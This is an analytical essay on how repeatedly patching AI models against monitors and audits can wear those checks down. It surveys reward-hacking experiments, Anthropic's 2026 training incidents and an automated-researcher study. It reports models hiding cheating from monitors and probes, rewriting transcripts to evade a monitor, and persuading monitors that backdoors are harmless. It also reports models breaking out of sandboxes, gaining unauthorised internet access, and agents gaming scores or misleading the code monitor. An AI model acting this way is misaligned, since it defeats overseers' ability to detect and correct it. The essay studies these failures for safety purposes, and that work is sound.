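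The inner-loop experiments also test only one of the three ways a check can stop flagging a cheating model. Their environments mostly offered one main exploit, so a model that kept cheating while its suspicion score fell had learned to make that exploit look less suspicious. Survival and rerouting don't require such learning, so good results from training against a strong monitor aren't evidence that patching is safe from either. Likewise, bad results with a weak monitor don't show that patching teaches models to hide their cheating.

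Choosing between runs by a monitor's score can also do harm. Zhou and Tao trained three models with one of their monitors as part of the reward. The model with the lowest average suspicion score, 0.020, cheated in 93% of its answers. The other two scored 0.127 and 0.154 and cheated in 13% or less. A developer who kept the model with the lowest score would have kept the one that cheated most. Three runs are too few to establish a trend, but once a patch has brought a check into the reward, selecting models by that check may be worse than choosing at random.

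A patch that penalises whatever a similar detector flags trains the model directly against a detector again. Evasion learned this way can carry over to the original check, so keeping that check out of the reward may not be enough to protect it.

### Which results apply to which patch

The results apply most directly to patches that add a penalty, because the experiments tested the same intervention. The outcome depends on how good the detector is, how large the penalty is, and how closely training keeps the model to the original. Wong and colleagues found that light or infrequent penalties didn't stop the cheating at all, while stronger ones stopped more of it but made the model more likely to evade a probe. In the most extreme setting, a double-weight penalty proportional to the probe's score, 40% of runs broke down and produced almost nothing but wrong answers.

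A carefully designed penalty can still repair the behaviour. Wong and colleagues used lessons from coding to redesign their monitors for two other tasks. In one, a model answering medical questions could earn partial credit by agreeing with a patient's mistaken diagnosis. With a more capable judge, a lower threshold and easier questions, this behaviour fell by about 23 percentage points, back to the rate of models trained without the loophole, with no loss of medical accuracy. In the other, a model writing biographies could raise its score by inventing facts. The improved judge suppressed this completely, but a probe with similar improvements reduced it by only 9 points.

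Researchers have also tested filtering, which they call screening. When Wong and colleagues screened with a probe, they saw no sign that the models learned to change the activations it read, though some models still cheated in ways the probe had missed from the start. Screening with a judge brought no benefit. In *Steering RL Training*, cheating rose above 20% in four screening runs and only one penalty run. Screening therefore seems less likely than a penalty to teach a model to evade a probe, but also less likely to stop the cheating.

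Patching by adding training examples is most like the method in which Cundy and Gleave's models learned from fixed pairs of answers. A model trained this way can't test variations against the detector, which may be why lying rose only gradually as the detector got worse. The comparison fits best when a detector helps choose or label the added examples. If people write the examples after reading transcripts, we can infer little about the result from the experiments.

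Probes can also supply positive reward. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used them to reward Gemma-3-12B for correcting or withdrawing its own false claims. They ran the probes on a frozen copy of the model so that training couldn't alter the activations the probes read. The full system produced 58% fewer false claims, but only 10 of those percentage points came from the model making fewer to begin with. The rest came from corrections that the monitoring system prompted. A developer who credited the whole improvement to the patched model would greatly overestimate the repair.

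The experiments on penalties have little bearing on closing loopholes, removing environments or rolling back, because none of these patches uses a detector's output as a training signal. Kaufmann and colleagues' framework gives a reason to prefer closing a loophole to penalising its use. When the exploit no longer earns reward, the model gains nothing by hiding it, so the conflict disappears for that exploit.

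Making the tasks easier is another patch that needs no detector. All of Wong and colleagues' unmonitored runs on a harder set of problems ended in reward hacking, compared with 60% on an easier set. In those 60%, the cheating began about 70 updates later on average. This agrees with Lyu and colleagues' finding that exploits are less attractive where honest answers often earn the reward. Wong and colleagues saw only minor changes when they doubled the length of the runs on easier problems, so the easier problems probably did more than delay the cheating.

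None of these experiments measures what happens when people repeatedly use a check's findings to patch a model. In the experiments on penalties and screening, the researchers chose a monitor and a way of using it before each run and then left the run alone. Wong and colleagues came closest when they redesigned their monitors for the medical and biography tasks, but they had labels showing which answers really cheated, whereas a developer who patches a production model has to rely on the check. To measure the effect of relying on it, an experiment would have to give one team the findings of a held-out check, let it patch and retrain over several rounds, and compare its models with those of a team that patched without seeing the findings. Separate labels hidden from both teams would show how much each set of models still cheated.

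## Patching loops reported by AI developers and automated researchers

Nobody has published an experiment like that on a production model. The closest substitutes appeared in 2026. Anthropic described its own outer loop in unusual detail, including its failures, and three researchers had teams of AI agents run a smaller loop with hidden tests.

### Patching the training environments

Anthropic has expanded its checks with each generation of models. It noticed only late in training that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was prone to reward hacking. Claude 4 was the first model family whose alignment it assessed during training, and Kutasov and colleagues note that this assessment revealed the family's tendency to misbehave in fictional dilemmas. According to Anthropic, by spring 2026 automated monitors were reviewing every environment before and during training, and people ruled on each flag.

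Notes to a reviewer and piled-up disclaimers prompted the three-day rollback of February 2026, during the training of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's account doesn't give rates for either behavior before or after the rollback. The model may have lost a general tendency to try to please the grader, or only these two signs of it. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), an April report on the same model, states that the company had mitigated the effects of reward hacking but not eliminated them. This is consistent with partial repair, but also with a model that kept the exploits nobody had noticed.

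The April freeze was a much larger patch. Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them, so it stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the review process. The environments it flagged had faults ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks. Fixing a reward so that it no longer reinforces cheating is the kind of patch most likely to repair a model. But the new review, like the old one, will miss any exploit that the reviewers and their tools can't recognise, and Anthropic acknowledges that some flawed environments get through review.

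When reviewers wrongly dismissed flags, they caused a different kind of harm. The environment went on rewarding an exploit, which was bad for the model, but the check remained as effective as before because the monitor could still recognise that exploit and flag it again.

For the April report, Anthropic tested a key component of its training monitor on a set of realistic reward hacks, and it caught about 90% of them often enough to raise a severe alert. In some of the hacks it missed, the model completed only the part of a task that the grader would look at. In another, the model stated a wrong answer so confidently that a grading model accepted it. The true catch rate is probably lower than 90%, because the test could include only hacks the researchers already knew about.

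They also asked Mythos Preview to rewrite transcripts of hacks that the monitor caught reliably, to make the hacks harder to detect. A single rewrite never brought a hack below the threshold for a severe alert. When the model could rewrite a transcript up to 50 times and see the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the hacks fell below the threshold. Anthropic considers this condition unrealistically harsh because it doesn't train against the monitor.

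If developers patch the exploits the monitor catches, the ones that survive should resemble those it misses. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a scan of later training that loosely fits this prediction. In roughly 2–3% of training episodes, Claude Mythos 5 recognised a constraint and then argued its way round it, and in 42% of those cases it reasoned that the tests wouldn't check. However, the overall rate was about the same for the older Claude Opus 4.6, which trained on a different mix of environments, so the scan provides no evidence that patching made such reasoning more common.

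### Training that reached the checks by accident

In 2026 Anthropic discovered that a technical error had given the code that computes rewards access to the chain of thought in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement-learning episodes. The error occurred only in computer-use tasks, office tasks and a small group of science environments. It also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic traced it to several misconfigurations and added safeguards during the freeze.

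The company doesn't know whether this changed how Mythos Preview reasons. The essay *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* counts the accident as at least the second independent one of its kind, and argues that it significantly reduces confidence that the model's reasoning would reveal an intent to misbehave. The accident isn't a case of repair or rerouting, but it matters for patching because researchers were choosing patches by reading transcripts they thought the reward didn't cover, and it did cover them in about one episode in twelve.

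After the incidents of summer 2026, Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and built a classifier to detect attempts to break out of an environment. In evaluations, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. In training, the model would usually lose its reward if the task ended early, so the classifier would act as a penalty. Anthropic therefore added a version to its training environments that was "modified to avoid incentivizing the model to evade this new monitoring". Filtering out the interrupted episodes would be one way to do this. A test on escape attempts that the classifier misses would show whether the modification works.

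OpenAI took similar steps after an incident of its own. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks. It also added monitors that alert staff within 30 minutes and trigger an automatic pause if staff can't resolve the alert in that time.

### Acting on what an audit finds

Anthropic's April report warns that the outer loop, which it calls "frequent iteration against evaluations", could overfit a model much as training on the evaluations would, especially if developers can change many things between attempts. It also acknowledges that the results of audits and monitors indirectly inform training.

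Anthropic's answer is to find the cause of a problem before patching it. When a model began refusing too many requests about AI safety research, researchers found that two existing datasets were out of balance and that certain stylistic features were triggering the refusals. They rebalanced the datasets without adding training data about safety research. The patches for blackmail took several months. Anthropic left some problems alone, including models reporting suspected wrongdoing on their own initiative, because it hadn't done enough work to understand them.

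It also keeps three sets of material separate. Audits and monitors serve as the final test, and nobody develops patches against them. When an audit or monitor reveals a problem, researchers write a simple evaluation that recreates it and refine their patches against that evaluation. The training data for the patch comes from a third source.

On this basis, Anthropic rates the risk of having overfitted its alignment evaluations as low. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on a later report from August, the blogger thezvi doubts that report's similar conclusion, arguing that people who know what they are going to measure will tend to manage it. The three-way split doesn't remove this difficulty, because each finding still comes from the audit and Anthropic still uses the audit to judge whether the patched model is good enough. A blind spot in the audit therefore affects all three sets.

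One patch from that spring was made without using the evaluations. While trying out Mythos Preview internally, Anthropic staff saw it take access it shouldn't have and destroy things to get round obstacles. Anthropic built new training environments that provoke and penalise this behaviour. It didn't test them against any evaluation, and it made them unlike both the evaluations and the situations in which staff had seen the behaviour. The model was rewarded only for avoiding the misbehaviour, not for finishing the task, so it had no reason to learn a more covert version. Anthropic argues that any improvement in real use must therefore come from generalisation, which would make it a repair. The reasoning is sound, but the company gives no figures for the improvement, and a more severe form of the same recklessness still appeared in Mythos 5.

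### A changed model that the standard audit missed

Qi, Wright and colleagues trained a model on 80 hackable environments, and it learned to cheat. An automated audit graded the model's overall alignment at 4.34 before this training and 4.20 afterwards, on a scale where lower is better. A general audit may therefore reveal little about cheating. A developer who used this grade to accept or reject models would have been slightly more willing to accept the model after it had learned to cheat.

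Yet its behaviour had changed a great deal. In a simulated cyberattack scenario, a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 from this research carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while eight production models never did. Anthropic kept the technical steps simple so that the test would measure willingness rather than skill. The audit missed the change because most of its situations had no visible grader. This gap was there from the beginning and did not result from patching, since nobody had patched anything in response to the audit.

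The experiment also supports the case for patching environments. Training on exploits that Anthropic's monitors or reviewers had already caught made the model willing to do serious harm in simulated settings quite unlike the original tasks. Closing exploits like these could therefore prevent much worse behaviour than the exploits themselves. The comparison with production models is loose, though, because some of the 80 environments were also used in production runs, among a great many others, and the production models went through other alignment training as well. The experiment also did not test what happens when a model trains on exploits the checks miss.

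### Tests modelled on the incidents

In 2026, Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems in four incidents during cybersecurity evaluations that a misconfiguration had left connected to the internet. Anthropic attributes the models' behaviour to recklessness and to what it calls biased reasoning, meaning that they read the evidence selectively to justify carrying on. The models had seen plenty of signs that they were on the real internet, but in the most serious case Mythos 5 kept stating that it was in a simulation.

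Anthropic's audits before release gave no warning of this, because none of them had included an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, and only the first used a few early environments that teach a model to respect boundaries. The second scored slightly worse on alignment evaluations, which was a faint signal, but the difference was within the usual variation between runs. Staff found the second version much more usable, and the company released it. Anthropic now considers leaving those environments out a mistake that probably made the model less aligned. The outer loop failed here because the check was not sensitive enough, not because repeated use had worn it out.

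Anthropic has since built simulations based on the incidents and made them a standard part of its testing before release. An automated auditor simulates the model's surroundings and tries to draw out bad behaviour. In one set of simulations, the model is given a cybersecurity exercise that can't be solved within the permitted scope. In another, it is given a coding task it can't finish without breaking out of its sandbox, the sealed environment it runs in. The table lists the models in Anthropic's order, with the share of runs in which each caused severe harm in the first set or tried to break out in the second.

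| Model | Severe harm in the cybersecurity exercise | Attempts to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The fall from 82% for Mythos 5 to about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 is weak evidence of a successful patch, because the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 did even better and Mythos 5 was far worse than every other model. Anthropic had also built the exercise around the incidents, the worst of which was a failure of Mythos 5, so almost any other model was likely to do better on it. The sandbox figures are more encouraging, since they fall fairly steadily from one generation to the next.

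### Why the fall doesn't establish repair

In every run where a model caused severe harm in the cybersecurity exercise, it had said that the situation was fake in some way. The rate of harm is therefore a product:

rate of harm = share of runs in which the model calls the situation fake × share of those runs in which it causes severe harm

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old model calls the situation fake in 90% of runs and causes harm in 91% of those, so it does both in 82% of all runs. A new model could lower that figure to 31% by still calling the situation fake in 90% of runs but causing harm in only 34% of those, which would be a real gain in restraint. It could also reach 31% by calling the situation fake in only 34% of runs and still causing harm in 91% of those. That improvement might vanish if something else convinced the model that the situation was fake. Anthropic reports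 that its newer models called the situation fake less often and caused harm in a smaller share of the runs where they did.

The newer models caused severe harm only after stating that the environment was simulated, but this is also only mildly reassuring because Mythos 5 repeatedly stated the same thing during the real incident. In the exercise, the environment was in fact a simulation, and Anthropic acknowledges that it can't remove this confounding factor.

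A model can also behave better because it recognises a test. OpenAI calls a model reward-seeking if it represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. OpenAI reports that training checkpoints of several leading models reason explicitly about what the grader will reward, without special prompting. A reward-seeking model that recognised the exercise as a test of restraint would show restraint, but might still behave badly where it expected no such test. A change in the rate of harm could therefore come from repair, from the model concluding that its conduct is being graded, which lowers the rate, or from it concluding that nothing in the exercise is real, which raises it.

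Replays of the original transcripts avoid part of this problem because their evidence comes from the real internet. Researchers gave each model a transcript up to the point just before a harmful action and sampled its next step. On the Mythos 5 transcript, Mythos 5 held back about 23% of the time, Mythos 5.1 about 85% and Opus 5 every time. On a transcript from an internal research model, Mythos 5.1 held back about 75% of the time but Opus 5 almost never did. The repair therefore looks more general in Mythos 5.1 than in Opus 5. But the replays cover only one step, and Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 were continuing histories that other models had written.

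### What the held-out evaluation of biased reasoning adds

Anthropic built a separate evaluation that scores a model's reasoning instead of its actions. The researchers ran its 12 simulated scenarios five times for each model. A grading model rates the bias in the reasoning from 1 (best) to 10. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, Opus 5 about 1.7, and Mythos 5.1 about 1.6.

These scores are more informative than a fall in scores on a familiar test because Anthropic hadn't been tracking biased reasoning closely, or measuring it across training runs, until it analysed the incidents. Researchers therefore couldn't have used this measure to choose the earlier changes to training, and the improvement must be a side effect of changes they made for other reasons. They could also run the evaluation on saved checkpoints. Opus 5 averaged about 4.4 early in its reinforcement learning and about 1.7 near the end.

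Another experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of a patch. Researchers took a checkpoint from midway through Mythos 5's reinforcement learning, which had an average score of about 5.2, and trained it on a broader set of alignment environments. In some environments of this type, researchers make an ordinary task impossible and reward the model only for accepting that it can't be done. The resulting model averaged about 2.8, while the released Mythos 5, which came from the same checkpoint, averaged about 4.1. This is the best evidence of repair in Anthropic's reports because the evaluation was separate from the training it measured.

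The evaluation isn't fully independent of the incident tests. It uses the same auditing tool and some similar scenarios, and the researchers picked scenarios in which Mythos 5 and other production models showed biased reasoning. Its scores also don't track harm very closely. Opus 4.6 showed more biased reasoning than Mythos 5 on this evaluation but caused severe harm in 21% of cybersecurity runs, compared with 82% for Mythos 5.

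The evaluation also depends on models writing down the reasoning that guides them, and that text can mislead a monitor. When researchers ran one of Anthropic's existing monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, it flagged about 1% of the model's actions, because the chain of thought led it to classify the environment as simulated. Without the chain of thought, it flagged about 50%. The biased-reasoning evaluation has an advantage here because it scores such justifications.

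TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports on a 25-scenario reward-hacking benchmark from Gray Swan, an AI security firm. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated at a rate of 0.8%, the lowest of any model, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 at 4.1%, while models from several other companies had double-digit rates. Because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic built the benchmark, a low rate on it is better evidence of honest work than a low rate on their own tests. The results don't show how much patching contributed, because they compare different companies' models rather than one model before and after a patch.

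### A controlled loop run by AI agents

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes the closest thing to a controlled outer loop. The researchers had AI agents try to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in open models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. These included sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in the data a model processes).

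Five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. In every round, an agent went through the following steps:

1. It read a survey of earlier research and the results that the other agents had posted.
2. It proposed a training method and described it in a short paper, which it couldn't change after seeing the result.
3. A monitor read the code and rejected any method that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.
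4. The agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
5. A separate program tested the model on three to five safety benchmarks and returned the scores.

A method's score on each benchmark was the fraction it closed of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. For example, raising the result from 0.4 to 0.7 would close half the gap. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these fractions, which falls below the ordinary average when progress is uneven. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third has an ordinary average of 57% but a geometric mean of 40%.

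Chen and colleagues report that the agents tried between 44 and 221 methods per failure. The agents never saw a test question, but they received numerical scores after each attempt. Each benchmark had only about 200 examples on average. With that much feedback, the description-length bound allows an error larger than the whole range of scores. Only tests that the agents hadn't used could show whether the gains were real.

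### How the tests were separated

For each failure, Chen and colleagues kept one more benchmark hidden from the agents. The agents' instructions never mentioned it, and the operating system blocked access to its data. The table shows how much of the gap the best method closed on the benchmarks the agents could optimise, and how the hidden benchmark differed from them. The researchers repeated the test on a larger model, and the last column gives its size relative to the original.

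| Failure | Gap closed | Hidden benchmark | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | Text-adventure games | 2× |
| Deception | 82% | A new incentive to deceive | 4.5× |
| Prompt injection | 79% | An agent using tools | 2× |
| Complying with disguised harmful requests | 67% | A new type of disguise | 1.8× |
| Social bias | 60% | Two-person scenes, new occupations | 2× |
| Privacy violation | 57% | A different regulation | 3.7× |
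| Power seeking | 41% | Unseen games from the same benchmark | 4.7× |
| Hallucination | 40% | Checking summaries | 2.7× |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | Science questions | 2× |
| Sycophancy | 26% | New questions with repeated pushback | 2× |

For all ten failures, the method at the top of the agents' leaderboard also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The researchers then used the hidden benchmark once themselves, to choose which of the leading methods to test further. Because the benchmark had now influenced that choice, they relied on Petri, an automated audit that nobody had used to choose methods. In Petri, one model invents new scenarios and talks with the model under test. The chosen methods outperformed the untrained models on almost every failure, in conversations of one, three and five turns, and the gains also held on the larger models.

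Chen and colleagues also found that audit results improved as scores on the optimised benchmarks rose. If the agents had mainly learned to beat the benchmarks, audit results should have stayed flat or got worse. Within these limits, the loop produced repairs rather than just higher benchmark scores.

That result depended on having several checks. When the agents optimised a single benchmark, their methods didn't generalise. This is direct evidence that repeated patching against one check can produce a good score without the improvement the score is supposed to measure, even though no model trained on the check.

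The study's safeguard against damage to other abilities could miss small losses. It rejected a method only if the model's score on a test of general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions dropped by more than sampling error could explain. Scores for following instructions fell with all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Each fall was small enough to pass, because the test could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Although no single fall is conclusive, a fall in all ten is hard to attribute to noise. A search that keeps whatever passes a threshold can end up selecting methods that do damage just too small for the threshold to detect.

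### Human researchers and cheating agents

For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety research contributed 30 ideas for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on them. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Starting the agents from human ideas made no measurable difference.

The human baseline resembles the team that patches without seeing the check's findings, since the researchers got no feedback and couldn't revise their ideas. But each human idea was tested only once, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues note that this inflates the agents' score, and they don't treat the result as a direct comparison. The humans and agents were also scored on the benchmarks that the agents had been optimising. Measuring a leak would require knowing whether the agents'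 lead shrinks on the hidden benchmark.

Some agents tried to cheat the outer loop itself. A monitor reviewed all 1,601 attempts, and a fuller reading of the suspicious ones confirmed cheating in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping that noise would raise the score. In ten, it built training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight, it tried to mislead the monitor that approved its code. Some attempts did more than one of these. Only the resubmissions ever worked, and none became a reported method. Human researchers can also rerun an experiment until it comes out well without thinking of it as cheating.

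### What the study leaves untested

The agents saw scores but not transcripts of what the models had done wrong. Researchers who patch a production model usually read such transcripts, which gives them a better chance of finding the cause and far more detail about the check. The study therefore provides little evidence about which effect is stronger.

The researchers also used the audits to look for failures they had already named. For each failure, they told the auditing model to invent new situations that would draw out the same behaviour the benchmarks measured. A method that replaced one kind of misbehaviour with another that nobody was testing for would still have looked like a repair. The target models were also small, so they were less likely than leading models to recognise an audit.

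In a separate trial with a much stronger model, an agent running Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 for about 60 hours and tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, brought the checkpoint's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. The agent was optimising Petri audits directly, so Petri was no longer a held-out check. The researchers rejected any method that made the model more aware of being evaluated, which guards against one way a model can pass the audits without being fixed.

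Chen and colleagues measured their models straight after the patch and didn't test whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. This is the most important omission because the training after a patch drives the rerouting in a production loop.

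## Fixing what a check finds while keeping the check informative

A held-out check is useful only if developers act on its results, but each patch based on those results makes the next clean result weaker evidence. Several remedies reduce this loss, though most make patching slower or more expensive. None removes it completely, because responding to a check lets it influence the next model.

### Fixing the general cause

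A narrow patch closes the exploits that a check flagged, while a general patch changes whatever made them possible, so it can also close exploits that the check doesn't recognise. If the general patch makes the model less inclined to cheat, it also prevents the model from switching to another exploit when one is closed.

During its freeze in April 2026, Anthropic fixed the environments it had flagged. It also made all rewards and environments conform to an agreed specification and asked environment owners to test their own work. A specification also applies to environments where the monitors flagged nothing, so the exploits it closes depend less on what the monitors can detect. The drawback was that this work required a freeze.

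Changing a model's general character is less reliable. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training models on either aligned or misaligned documents to shape their behaviour before later training. The choice of documents affected behaviour in situations close to the training data, but the effect shrank in less similar situations. When the models acted as agents, both kinds performed no differently from a model that had skipped this stage.

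A broad patch can also leave a fault that appears only under narrower conditions. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code, which made it broadly misaligned, and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. After all 10,000, the model gave almost no misaligned answers on the standard evaluation. But when the researchers added a system prompt about coding, which resembled the original bad data, a substantial share of its answers to two of the eight questions were still misaligned. Developers testing a broad patch should include situations that resemble the training in which the model learned the fault.

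### Separating the people who check from the people who patch

One team can run the check and read the transcripts while another maintains the training. The second team learns only whether the model passed, or at most the broad category of the fault, such as "copies answers". Like the Ladder, this separation limits how closely the patches can fit the test cases. If a team reuses 1,000 cases for ten rounds, the description-length bound gives a margin of about 7 points when each round returns only a pass or fail, and about 11 points when it returns one of eight categories.

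The separation can also keep patches from concentrating on the exploits the check recognises, an effect the bound doesn't cover. In the earlier example, a model used 100 exploits equally often and the check recognised 80 of them. Suppose the patching team knows only that the model cheats, so the team hardens all the environments and closes 70% of the open exploits in each round, whether or not the check recognises them. The table assumes no rerouting.

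| Situation | Model cheats in | Check flags |
|---|---|---|
| Before any patch | 50% | 40% |
| One round, patchers read the transcripts | 10% | 0% |
| One round, patchers see only a fail | 15% | 12% |
| Two rounds, patchers see only a fail | 4.5% | 3.6% |

After one round, the team that read the transcripts has the better model. But its check now flags nothing, so it has no reason to continue. The other team's model still fails its check, so that team keeps working and overtakes the first in the second round. With full rerouting, both models would still cheat in 50% of episodes, but only the other team's check would detect it.

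The example makes the second team's task look easier than it is, because finding exploits without seeing any takes much more work. If the team closed only 10% of the open exploits in each round, it would need 16 rounds to bring cheating below 10%. Without transcripts it also can't diagnose why the model cheated, and diagnosis is the main reason to expect a patch to repair a model. Giving the patchers only a broad category of exploit is a compromise between sharing the transcripts and withholding them. The patchers then know where to look, and may close other exploits in the category that the check would have missed.

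People change teams and talk to colleagues, so the people who write patches are better separated from those who run the check if the latter work for another organisation. Anthropic has given METR, an independent evaluator, wide access to transcripts and employees, initially for eight weeks, to investigate Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents. A similar but lasting arrangement could keep a check's details from everyone who writes patches, though the developer would have to trust the outside organisation with its unreleased models.

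### Dividing the checks into groups

A developer with several checks can train on some, use others to guide patches and hold the rest in reserve. The developer uses the findings of a reserve check only to decide whether to stop or release the model, never to choose a patch. If patches have shifted the model to exploits that the guiding checks miss, a reserve check that recognises different exploits may still catch it.

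Developers who intend to keep a check in reserve also need procedures to make sure it stays there. Redwood Research speculates that Anthropic's reward code gained access to the chain of thought because many groups were building environments in parallel and nobody was directly responsible for preventing this mistake. It estimates that reading 100 random samples of what the reward code received would probably have revealed the error. If 8% of samples contain the error, the chance that 100 random samples include at least one with the error is 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰, or more than 99.9%.

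The main drawback of keeping a check in reserve is that the developer can't use it to guide repairs. If the developer reserves its best check, it has to base its patches on weaker ones, and the model may reach the final test with faults that the best check would have revealed months earlier.

### Whether any check has to be reserved

In a comment on *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that developers need at least one test, and ideally several, that reveals what a model is really thinking. He says they must not train on such a test or on "anything remotely similar to it". He sees no strong principled reason to train on behaviour and not on the chain of thought, but he considers the chain of thought the best candidate for a test that developers don't train on.

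This standard requires more than keeping a check out of the reward. A patch that adds fictional dilemmas in the style of the check would violate the standard, even if the dilemmas shared no text with the check.

Bronson Schoen's case for a held-out detector depends on the order in which a model produces its behaviour. The model's internal computations produce its reasoning, which leads to its actions. A developer who trains on the actions can still examine the reasoning, and one who trains on the reasoning can still examine the internal computations, but one who trains on the internal computations has no earlier stage left to examine.

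Neel Nanda has said that losing one internal check needn't mean losing the others. He also distinguishes two ways of training against a probe. If the probe stays fixed, developers can probably train a new one afterwards for evaluation. If they retrain the probe every hundred steps and keep training against it, the model may end up with internal representations that no probe can easily read. He expects regular retraining to change behaviour more effectively, so developers would be tempted to use it.

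The essay itself goes further than Nanda, suggesting that developers could perhaps train on all their checks if these were diverse enough. Honest work might then be the easiest way to satisfy every check at once. As evidence it cites an Anthropic experiment that trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to hide backdoors in code:

- Against a monitor that saw only the finished code, the model used its reasoning to design more sophisticated backdoors.
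- Against a monitor that also read the reasoning, it used the reasoning to persuade the monitor that the backdoor was harmless.
- Against both monitors at once, it couldn't use its reasoning to hide backdoors more successfully without alerting the monitor that read it.

This is encouraging, but the researchers knew what to look for because they had asked for the backdoors. A developer who trained a production model on every available check would not have that knowledge. One commenter objects that a held-out test is how developers can tell whether training has produced good behaviour or hidden misbehaviour, and that giving it up should count as an emergency measure.

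The essay's author replies that people can also judge a training method by thinking through what it rewards, and points out that parents rarely hold back from teaching children how to behave just to test them later. Kokotajlo's rule might also require developers never to train a model on anything close to high-stakes situations, and the author worries that the model may then not behave well in them.

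The last point is a real drawback of reserving checks, but none of these replies covers how a developer would discover that its checks weren't diverse enough. Experiments on models with known faults could show whether a set of checks is diverse enough, if the results also held for production models. Until that evidence exists, Kokotajlo's and Schoen's position is the safer one for a developer that has several checks. A developer with only one good check faces a harder choice, because if it reserves that check, it has nothing to guide its patches.

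### Replacing and recalibrating checks

Once patches have closed most of the exploits a check can detect, the developer needs a check that detects different ones. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* notes that adding new checks late in the process becomes more desirable as the number of rounds grows. A new check can reveal exploits that survived the patches and ones the model has since switched to.

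Developers can also run a new check on old checkpoints and transcripts. If it finds cheating that the old check passed, they learn something about the old check's blind spot. Anthropic searched its records twice after the 2026 incidents. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and led to the disclosure of three incidents, but it missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth. The second search covered roughly 481 million transcripts and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged. It found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

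A new check takes time to build and has no track record. It may also miss the same problems as the old one, particularly if the same people design it. *Putting up Bumpers* suggests testing the whole set of checks with a red team, a group of researchers who know every check and try to build a misaligned model that passes them all. If they succeed, they have found a gap, but failure is weaker evidence that the checks work, because a model can be misaligned in far more ways than any team can try. Redwood Research is unsure whether today's assessment techniques alone could reliably catch a misaligned frontier model a year from now.

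Recalibrating a check takes less work than replacing it, but it helps only when a model has evaded the check without degrading it. The developer collects honest work from the current model, perhaps on tasks where cheating is impossible, and sets the threshold so that the check flags a fixed share of that work, such as 2%. This would fully restore the evaded check in the earlier example, and the Qwen3-8B experiments suggest that such cases may be common.

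To test whether recalibration worked, the developer also needs examples of the current model cheating, which people have to find and label without using the check. Even then, a new threshold can't show that a model has rerouted, because most of the labelled examples will be exploits the developer already knows about.

### Recording and timing the use of checks

A log of every run of a check lets a developer judge how far to trust a clean result. It can record the model, the result, who saw it and what they decided. The decisions matter more than the number of runs. Two runs that led a developer to rebuild the environments influenced training far more than 200 runs whose results nobody looked at. The log should also include decisions to leave training unchanged, because those depend on the check's results too.

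With a log, the developer can tell when to retire a check, but logging doesn't block any of the ways a check wears out. It takes little beyond the discipline to keep it up. However, it can't record what people remember about a check when they design an environment.

How often a developer runs a held-out check also matters. In the Qwen3-8B experiments, the monitors that degraded tended to do so gradually, so a few runs during training would give earlier warning than a single run at the end. But each extra result also gives the developer another opportunity for hill-climbing, either by keeping the checkpoint with the best score or by changing the training whenever the score gets worse.

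A fixed schedule with a single permitted response avoids most of this. The developer could run the check at ten points chosen in advance, stop training if it fires, and otherwise continue unchanged. Repeated runs make a false alarm more likely. If the check wrongly fires 2% of the time and the errors are independent, ten runs give an 18% chance of stopping training on a sound model.

### Stopping when a reserve check fires

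*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes Beren Millidge, who compares repeated attempts at alignment to running many statistical tests. He suggests that a model should face more scrutiny the more rounds of fine-tuning it has gone through. He also suggests keeping a set of data or interpretability tools that nobody ever trains against, and abandoning the whole process if any of them flags a problem.

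The extra scrutiny is necessary because each restart gives a misaligned model another chance to pass. Suppose every attempt produces a misaligned model and the reserve check misses one in ten of them. If the developer restarts after every failure, the chance that a misaligned model passes within ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. To keep that chance below 10%, the check could miss only about one in a hundred. These figures are still optimistic if the attempts resemble one another, because patches may make later models more likely to pass.

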